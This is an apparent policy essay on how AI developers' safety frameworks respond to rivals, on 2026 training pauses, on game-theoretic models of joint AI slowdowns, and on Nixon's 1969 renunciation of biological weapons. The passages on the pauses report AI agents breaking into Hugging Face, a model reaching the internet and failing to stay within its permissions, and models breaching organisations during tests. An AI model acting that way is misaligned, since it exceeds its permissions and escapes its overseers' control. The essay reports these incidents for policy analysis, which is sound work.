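OpenAI adopted its clause on rivals in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

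Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach.

Google DeepMind bases its clause on the same idea as Anthropic's. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company calls the safety of frontier models a global public good. It adds that some precautions would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, which is close to a weakest-link view. This passage is in version 3.1, which dates from April and was still the latest version in late July, according to Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

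Google DeepMind also considers rivals' models when deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse to cause severe harm. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the extra risk from its own release likely to be low. It may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level matches the security of comparable models.

| Company | Starting point | How rivals can change it |
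|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Precautions it can manage alone | It does more if it has a clear lead or if all close rivals are careful |
| OpenAI | Its full safeguards | It may do less if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | An acceptable level of remaining risk | It may judge its own added risk low if similar public models have few safeguards |

A single careless developer could therefore loosen the limits at all three companies. If a fourth company released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its requirements, Google DeepMind could count its own added risk as small, and Anthropic would no longer have a field of careful rivals to match. The running example pessimistically assumed that one defection could undo a joint restriction. Under these clauses, that could happen without anyone breaking a promise.

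Reasoning about added risk also has the weakness Glover found in the case of the bandits and the beans. If three companies each add a tenth to the danger the careless model already poses, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they add almost a third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit this, provided it covers how other companies are likely to respond.

### The pauses of 2026

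Companies halted some of their work in 2026, mostly after accidents. The rival clauses had little influence on these decisions.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

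OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified the company's new model Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger protection. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The September halt was more serious. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November, the model reached the internet on September 20 through a faulty network setting, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

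In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. By the end of August it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses were narrower than its decision in November to put off pre-training its next model, which delayed the whole model.

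| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date |
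| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Until at least January |

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Neither company could have built its model in response to an 11-day halt, so these launches show how close the race was but don't show what OpenAI lost by stopping.

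OpenAI soon resumed releasing powerful models. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Limiting access cost OpenAI less than withholding the model entirely, because it could still earn some revenue while keeping the model from most people who might misuse it.

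### What the pauses reveal about cost

The halts show that a leading company can stop quickly and survive. According to IT之家, OpenAI has since built what it calls a control room, which can cut off output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI therefore cannot easily claim that a pause is technically impossible.

They are much weaker evidence of the competitive cost of a long pause. Eleven days is less than a fifth of the time rivals have typically needed to match a leading model, and existing models stayed on sale. If a company loses most of its customers only after a rival overtakes it, a four-month halt could be very costly even though a short one costs almost nothing. Multiplying the cost of an 11-day pause by ten would then badly underestimate the cost of a 110-day pause.

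OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop in August and September. It needed to repair its systems, and another escape could have brought lawsuits or new laws. A pause can be worthwhile for the company it protects even if it does nothing to reduce the risk from others. So these halts are weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a real loss for everyone's safety.

For the same reason, these cases are weak evidence about whether rivals would follow a pause. OpenAI stopped because of faults in its own systems, and a rival without those faults had no particular reason to copy it. Anthropic and Google kept releasing models, but that does not show they would ignore a pause that OpenAI offered as the first step towards a joint one.

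The benefit of such short pauses is also small. Take the more hopeful assumption used earlier, that safety research halves the danger in a year if the leader stops. An eleven-day pause would then remove about 2% of the risk. At a 5% probability of catastrophe, that is worth 0.1 in the running example, against a cost of 2 for acting alone. A six-week pause would remove almost 8% and be worth about 0.4. Pauses this short make sense only if they cost far less than the unilateral restriction in the example, and they probably do.

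Anthropic's six-week delay in November is the better test, because six weeks is two thirds of the usual time to match a leading model and Anthropic chose to delay while its own Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead. But a delay in pre-training affects products only months later. If Anthropic loses its lead in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the delay caused it, because companies overtake each other every few months anyway.

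A company that takes permanent precautions while its rivals do not may fall further behind than one that stops work for two weeks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases its use of computing power by about 20%. If that applies to all the work OpenAI stopped in September, 55 days of monitoring use as much computing power as the 11-day halt left idle. According to IT之家, OpenAI also accepts that its stricter checks during training slow its releases.

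### Attempts to slow down together

Some people in the industry have tried to replace these separate halts with a joint slowdown. Their attempts include a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

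Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Under a weakest-link rule, his reluctance could matter more than the support of Amodei, Altman and Musk.

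OpenAI has begun to carry out its pledge. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, about nine weeks after the essay, announces a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to independently assess whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangements include a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, conversations with employees, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and on what the assessors may publish.

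The program is still a pilot, and the assessors' independence will depend on how OpenAI applies those rules, especially when the assessors want to publish something unwelcome. Assessors do not slow AI development by themselves, but other companies could learn from them whether OpenAI is as careful as it claims. Anthropic needs such evidence before its promise to match careful rivals can take effect.

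Altman's pledge suggests that whether rivals follow a company's safety measure depends on how much they would have to give up. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. A second company also accepted evaluators within days of the first. Both measures let a company continue at nearly full speed, so rivals might not copy a long pause as readily.

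## When would rivals stop together though neither would stop alone?

The calculations so far assumed values for the defection odds and the chance of being followed, but both depend on what each rival gains by continuing after the other has stopped. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out these values from the rivals' interests. It also explains why rivals can break an agreement that is worth having. The probability of catastrophe may be high enough to justify a joint restriction but too low to stop either party from cheating.

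### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two equally matched countries face the losses in the running example. A country loses 1 by stopping. If only one stops, it loses another 1 in competitive position, which its rival gains. The risk of losing 100 falls by half if both stop and by a tenth if only one does. The tables show each country's result relative to a race in which both continue, with A's result first.

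At a 4% probability of catastrophe:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 1, 1 | −1.6, 1.4 |
| A continues | 1.4, −1.6 | 0, 0 |

A does better by continuing whether B stops (1.4 against 1) or continues (0 against −1.6). The same is true for B, so both continue and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, two suspects each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, developed the game in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*).

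At a 10% probability of catastrophe:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | −1, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now A does better by stopping if B stops (4 rather than 2), but still does better by continuing if B continues. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, are that both countries stop or both continue, because in either case neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

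In the stag hunt, a joint stop holds without punishment as long as each country expects the other to keep to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country would cheat even if it were certain that the other would not, so an agreement needs a penalty for cheating. At 4%, cheating gains a country only 0.4, so any reliable penalty larger than that would be enough.

| Probability of catastrophe | If the other stops | If the other continues | Result |
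|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Continue | Continue | Both prefer the race |
| 2% to 5% | Continue | Continue | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% to 20% | Stop | Continue | Stag hunt |
| Above 20% | Stop | Stop | Each stops whatever the other does |

The thresholds of 2% for a joint restriction and 20% for a unilateral one were worked out earlier, but the 5% threshold is new. When the probability of catastrophe is between 2% and 5%, a joint restriction is justified, but both countries have a reason to break it.

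### When the winner takes the prize

In the running example, the competitive cost is a fixed amount. People who think of AI as a race usually imagine something larger, a prize for whoever builds superintelligence first.

Suppose a safe win is worth *W* to the winner and the loser loses the same amount. The system that arrives first causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, and each side loses *D* if that happens. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. If neither builds, neither gains or loses anything.

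A country that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − *p*) × *W* − *p* × *D*. If it holds back too, it gets zero. Cheating therefore doesn't pay once

*p > W / (W + D)*

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the joint stop becomes stable when the probability of catastrophe reaches 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

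The formula leaves out how bad it is to lose the race, because nobody loses a race to a rival that has stopped. But the harm from losing does affect whether the parties want an agreement. If losing does no harm and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer a race to a joint stop when the risk is below 5.3%, which game theorists call a deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from a deadlock in each round. A player earns more by developing unsafely whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points, while two unsafe players can expect 68 if no disaster strikes. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones once the risk accumulated over the race exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%.

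The answer depends largely on how leaders weigh victory against catastrophe. For a government that mainly wants its country to survive, a ratio of nine or more seems reasonable. A leader who hopes, like Bostrom, to live 1,400 years would weigh the two differently. With Bostrom's figures, the formula gives a threshold of 97%, the same as his limit for a permanent ban.

### Why stopping alone fails, and when it doesn't

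In this model, stopping alone leaves a country worse off unless catastrophe is certain. If the rival builds anyway, stopping doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, and the country exchanges an even chance of winning for certain defeat. A country might therefore refuse to stop alone at a 60% risk of catastrophe and gladly sign an agreement to stop together at 11%, without contradicting itself.

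The result follows from the assumption that only the first system matters. Suppose instead that the loser finishes its system too, and that this system is just as likely to be dangerous. Let *k* be the chance that a dangerous second system still causes a catastrophe after the winner has safely built the first. By staying out, a country gives up an even chance at the prize, which costs it *W* compared with racing. But it also avoids adding a second danger, worth *p × k × D*. Stopping alone now pays if

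*p > W / (k × D)*

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and nothing can contain the second system (*k* = 1), the threshold for stopping alone is 11.1%, barely above the 10% for a joint stop. If the winner has an even chance of containing it, the threshold is 22%. If *k* is below one ninth, no probability of catastrophe justifies stopping alone.

If the country that won the AI race with a safe system couldn't protect everyone from later systems, even a country with no hope of an agreement may do better to stay out of the race.

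### How much trust a joint stop needs

No country can be certain that its rival will stop. If *s* is the probability that the rival stops, the threshold becomes *W / (W + s × D)* in the winner-takes-all model and *2 / (10 + 30 × s)* in the running example. For the winner-takes-all model, the table assumes that only the first system matters and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

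| Chance that the rival stops | Required probability, running example | Required probability, winner takes all |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 5.4% | 11% |
| 70% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| 40% | 9.1% | 21.7% |
| 10% | 15.4% | 52.6% |
| 0% | 20% | 100% |

For defection odds of 0.3, the required probability is 6.5%, compared with 3.4% in the earlier calculation. That calculation assumed there would be no agreement without this country. Here the country has the more tempting option of carrying on while its rival may have stopped. A country whose refusal would end the talks can use the 3.4% threshold, but one that could sign and then cheat will be tempted to do so unless the probability of catastrophe is at least 6.5%.

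*The Manhattan Trap* makes the best-known argument that the race for superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. They also assume that states understand this and put their own survival first. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and examines what would follow.

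A rational state should prefer that nobody races, because a country would have to avoid three dangers to benefit from winning. First, a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres before the system was finished. Second, a system able to defeat great powers would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Third, even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people enough power to escape democratic checks.

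The paper illustrates this with an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, which would be an easy condition to meet.

Another example in the same paper is far less encouraging. The United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build one. Both examples use invented numbers, and the difference between 11% and 90% comes mostly from how bad it is to be left behind. The paper makes a good case that mutual restraint would be better than a race,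 but it leaves open how much trust that would require.

### A pause that can still win

A country that holds back has better prospects in Roussel and colleagues' analysis. They define a "pause" as developing superintelligence with maximum safety, and the country that pauses may still develop it first.

The thresholds given earlier, 1.6 for a joint pause and 8.9 for a lone one, apply to equally capable states when racing carries a 15% risk and the uncertainty is 0.1 on the model's scale. If both states pause or both race, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −*C*.

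If the rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*) by racing. The two are equal when *C* is about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing gives 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15 × *C*, and racing gives 0.425 − 0.15 × *C*. These are equal when *C* is about 8.9. In general, for equally capable states,

*joint pause: C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) / (2d) − 1*

*lone pause: C ≥ (1 − d) × W × (e^B − 1) / (2d) − 1*

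where *d* is the risk from racing, *W* the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1) and *B* the risk divided by the uncertainty, here 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5.

Pausing alone can be worthwhile in this model because the careful state sometimes wins, which prevents the rival from deploying a dangerous system. In the winner-takes-all model above, a country that stops has no chance of winning.

The two thresholds describe how bad a catastrophe must be, and they can't be turned into required probabilities because a state in this model takes on more risk by cutting more corners, which also makes it faster. If the risk from racing doubles to 30%, the threshold for a joint pause falls from 1.6 to 0.6, but the threshold for a lone pause rises from 8.9 to 21, because the pausing state would then win less than 5% of the time.

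Differences in capability also affect when each state should pause. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. The formulas then imply that it should pause once *C* exceeds 1.4, even if its rival races. The weaker state will join the pause only if *C* exceeds 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the other state tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, the leader can pause without any agreement and expect its rival to follow. A clear lead may therefore favour a joint pause more than equality does, provided that the state behind also fears catastrophe.

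Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger as serious. They cite opinion polls, a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause that more than 30,000 people signed, and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded. These are signs of concern, but signing a letter or funding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

### Agreeing to go more slowly

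Abraham and colleagues model a milder kind of restraint. In their model, two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one of them is certain to succeed. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety.

The country that builds AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

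*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating while its rival does not.

For example, suppose being first is worth 20 more than being second, and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a gain worth 0.3 × 20 = 6. If each country would lose 90 in a catastrophe, an agreement to go slowly becomes stable when acceleration adds at least 6.7 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If the slower country would win 40% of the time, 2.2 points are enough.

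In this model, a country never gains by going slowly alone, however dangerous acceleration is, because both countries suffer the full harm whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. This is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results would change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one.

### Once the race is under way

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a bleaker conclusion. He argues that even a very large catastrophe will not deter countries that are already racing. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it and *π* the probability that it is safe, and suppose the loser gets none of the prize. A country that deploys first can expect *πV − (1 − π)D − I*. If its rival deploys first, it can expect *−(1 − π)D*. The catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it cancels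 out, and deploying first is better whenever

*V > I / π*

Deployment is worth its risk only if

*V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π*

With a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a catastrophe that costs 100, countries rush to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, though deploying isn't worth the risk until AGI is worth 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If catastrophe costs 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which countries deploy against their own interests.

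But Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival do so, and leaves out the possibility that both wait. If AGI is worth 20 in this example, a country gets −14 by deploying first and −20 by letting the rival deploy, but both get zero if neither deploys. A country that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait as well. The same is true throughout the suicide region, so all of it is a stag hunt. A joint stop would hold there if the countries trusted each other, but they race if they don't.

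Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while in his model each country assumes its rival will accelerate. The dispute is therefore more about whether countries already racing can come to expect restraint from each other than about the size of the danger.

### How much does the winner gain?

In most of these models, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint stop easier. Halving the gap between first and second place halves Abraham and colleagues' threshold. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 for a joint pause and 5.9 for a lone one. In Tan's example, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives 40% of the prize.

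*The Manhattan Trap* argues the opposite, since the advantage that makes winning attractive also makes the race more dangerous. Both effects can occur. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, doubling the value of winning raises the probability of catastrophe needed to sustain an agreement from 10% to 18%. The agreement still holds if the same change also raises the actual probability of war or loss of control from 11% to 20%, but it breaks down if the change adds little danger.

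### One decision or many

Most of these models let each side choose only once. Real developers can change course every few months, so one that cheats on an agreement to stop gains less, because its rivals will soon resume development too.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game, in which both countries go slowly until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If profits before AGI arrives are the same at either pace, the threshold is multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. With a 10% chance per round, the expected gain from cheating in the example above falls from 6 to 0.6, and an agreement holds if acceleration adds 0.7 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe instead of 6.7. This assumes that the other country notices within one round. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* likewise gives a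 cheat little more than an even chance of winning if its rival finds out quickly.

The protection weakens as AGI gets closer. When the chance of building it in the next round reaches 50%, the required increase in risk is back up to 3.3 points. If both sides knew which round would be the last, they would cheat in that round, and because both would expect this, the agreement would fail in every earlier round too. So an agreement that holds easily for years could fail just before the most dangerous systems arrive.

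Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that repetition can also increase instability. In his first model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes adds to the instability. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

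Fudenberg and Koh let two companies adjust their speed continuously. Instead of stopping for good, the companies can "pace", advancing only as fast as safety research does. The result depends on the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster threatens while they race. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed, *α* the rate at which a company's progress raises its own profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes:

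*(1 − g) × (α − β)* and *(1 − g) × α*

Suppose that racing for a year raises a company's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then disaster hazards of 5% and 10% a year. Below 5%, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the threat of a race doesn't deter either of them. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 10%, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. These rates are high, since a hazard of 5% a year adds up to a 39% chance of disaster over ten years.

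Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If it advanced at 80% of full speed, they would fall to 2% and 4%, because the companies would then give up little growth by pacing. Hidden progress works against pacing, because a company that hides its new models can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

A leader may also lose little by slowing down first when the hazard is close to the upper cutoff. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with the hazard at nine tenths of that cutoff, the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows down. The leader's expected profits are only 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. If there is a fair chance that the rival will respond, that is a small loss to accept to find out whether it will.

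### When rivals disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way. Suppose instead that both regard catastrophe as nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts its probability at 20% and the other at 5%. The more worried country would keep an agreement to stop, but the other would break it because its estimate is below the 10% threshold. If the more worried country knows this, it will continue as well.

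Whether a joint stop is stable therefore depends on the lower estimate. Raising it from 5% to 11% would make an agreement possible, while raising the higher one from 20% to 40% would make no difference. Evidence that persuades the less worried government would do far more to help reach an agreement than evidence that further alarms the other.

Rivals may also disagree about whose system would be safer. A country that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe, as the country sees them. If catastrophe costs 100 and a country believes its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, the premium is 10. That is enough to offset the whole cost of deployment in the earlier example, so the country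 would deploy first even if AGI had no other value. Both countries may believe their own system is safer, and the more they fear catastrophe, the larger the premium. But if the rival can convincingly promise to wait, the premium disappears, because there is no riskier deployment to prevent.

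## Did the 1969 American renunciation of biological weapons lead others to follow?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. Many countries followed in law, through a treaty banning such weapons that opened for signature in April 1972 and now has more than 180 member states. But the Soviet Union, America's main rival, signed on the first day and then secretly expanded its own programme until it was the largest in history.

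In the running example, a one-in-four chance of being followed lowers the probability of catastrophe needed to justify acting alone from 20% to 8.75%. In 1969 the United States, a leading power, renounced biological weapons first and said it hoped others would do the same. How much this case supports going first elsewhere depends on what the United States gave up and how much of what followed was due to its example.

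### The review of 1969

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The US Army developed its weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland and tested them in the open air at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Its stockpile included anthrax and tularemia bacteria, which can kill, and three microbes meant only to make people too ill to fight.

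Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), a collection of official documents with commentary, attributes the request mainly to politics. Nerve gas from a test at Dugway had killed about 3,000 sheep in 1968, and an accident on Okinawa had exposed American soldiers to nerve agent. Critics were also attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. None of these episodes involved germs, but the public and Congress tended to treat chemical and biological weapons as one subject.

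Laird wanted to separate chemical weapons from biological ones because he considered chemical weapons necessary for deterrence and feared he would lose both to opposition to germ warfare. The summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that he told his staff to stop using the joint term "CBW". They also show that his department was late with its part of the study, so Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, moved the deadline from September to October.

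The president's National Security Council staff then set out four choices. The United States could keep all its biological weapons, keep only the incapacitating ones, keep only research for both attack and defence, or keep only defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed forces, favoured the last.

The council met on 18 November. According to the minutes in Mauroni's collection, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons because they were cheap, they might deter an attack, and nobody could verify what an enemy had. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, doubted that the weapons could deter anyone, because an attack might take two weeks to show its effects and retaliation in kind would take another two weeks to work. Laird said the country should renounce biological warfare and continue research on immunisation.

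Wheeler did not press the point. He said the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal defensive research programme. William Rogers, the secretary of state, said there was little disagreement. So the officials most likely to resist had largely given way before Nixon decided.

### What Nixon gave up, and what he left out

In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon renounced lethal biological weapons and every other method of biological warfare. He limited research to defence and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the existing stocks. He said this would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who ignored such restraints, because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes.

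The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), was a little looser than the public statement. It allowed research into the offensive properties of germs where this was necessary to develop a defence. Such research can be legitimate, since testing a vaccine against a weapon requires some knowledge of the weapon, but an outsider would find it hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack.

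Nixon's announcement also left out toxins, poisons produced by living organisms. Toxins are not alive and cannot spread from person to person, so officials could argue that they were chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping. The American arsenal contained two toxins, including botulinum toxin. Press reports soon claimed that government agencies disagreed about whether toxins were chemical or biological weapons. Mauroni notes that a naval officer had to explain to Kissinger how a toxin differs from a nerve agent.

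Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against these weapons, was among those who pressed for a wider ban. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, that circulated privately in January 1970. On 14 February Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, whether produced by organisms or by chemical synthesis.

The United States destroyed its biological stockpile over the next three years, but in 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. The amount had no military importance, but the case shows that even a government that has sincerely decided to stop may fail to make all its agencies comply.

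### Why stopping looked cheap

The council's staff saw no clearly defined military use for lethal biological weapons. The weapons' effects were hard to predict or confine, and in an all-out war they would add little to the damage from nuclear weapons. The staff also saw no deterrent value in incapacitating biological weapons, and thought they might help only in a surprise attack on a poorly defended country that could not retaliate.

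Nuclear weapons also made giving up biological ones less dangerous. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled that the president expected to answer a biological attack with a nuclear strike. Wheeler was less comfortable with this because a nuclear reply could lead to nuclear war, but he too said that the response would have to be either nuclear or a massive conventional attack.

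Ending the programme saved little money and gave up a capability that most of the government didn't want. Wheeler put the cost at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The agents decayed, so the army had to replace them regularly, and a year's supply of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 for 16 tons.

In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker reviews *The Biology of Doom*, Ed Regis's history of the American programme, and disputes part of the official explanation for the renunciation. Nixon had called the effects of biological weapons unpredictable and warned of global epidemics, but Tucker points out that field trials had shown the weapons to be fairly predictable. In the largest of a series of Pacific tests in 1964, a cloud of bacteria 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being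 infectious. And none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person.

If biological weapons worked, the United States had another reason to discourage other countries from acquiring them. Strategists called them a "poor man's atomic bomb" because a poor country could develop them at a fraction of the cost of a nuclear programme. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from a cheap means of mass killing and much to lose if others acquired one. Tucker thinks Nixon may have been trying to persuade other countries, misleadingly, that biological weapons were not worth having.

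He also thinks the Vietnam War probably influenced the decision. Renouncing germ warfare could soften criticism of the war while leaving the Pentagon free to modernise its chemical weapons, which it valued more. The minutes are consistent with this. Nixon wanted a positive public statement presenting the decision as an example of the right leadership, and he made clear that American forces would keep using tear gas.

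The United States gave up biological weapons alone, seeing little to lose, but kept chemical weapons, where it saw more to lose against the same rival. This is the best evidence that having little to lose mattered more than a wish to set an example. American intelligence estimated the Soviet chemical stockpile at about 275,000 tons, though it warned that the figure might be too high, and the United States had about 30,000. Officials who wanted to keep chemical weapons argued that giving them up unilaterally would weaken the American negotiating position. On the day he renounced biological weapons, Nixon promised only not to use chemical weapons first, and he kept a stockpile for retaliation.

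### How much did the example contribute to the treaty?

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons before Nixon acted. It presented a draft treaty at the disarmament talks in Geneva in the summer of 1969 and revised it on 26 August. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that only Canada had so far supported the draft. He gave it American support and hoped that other nations would follow.

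The renunciation made that support possible. The council's staff had noted that the United States could back the British draft only if it limited itself to defensive research. A treaty without the United States would have been worth far less, and the Soviet Union seems unlikely to have accepted one while the Americans kept their biological weapons.

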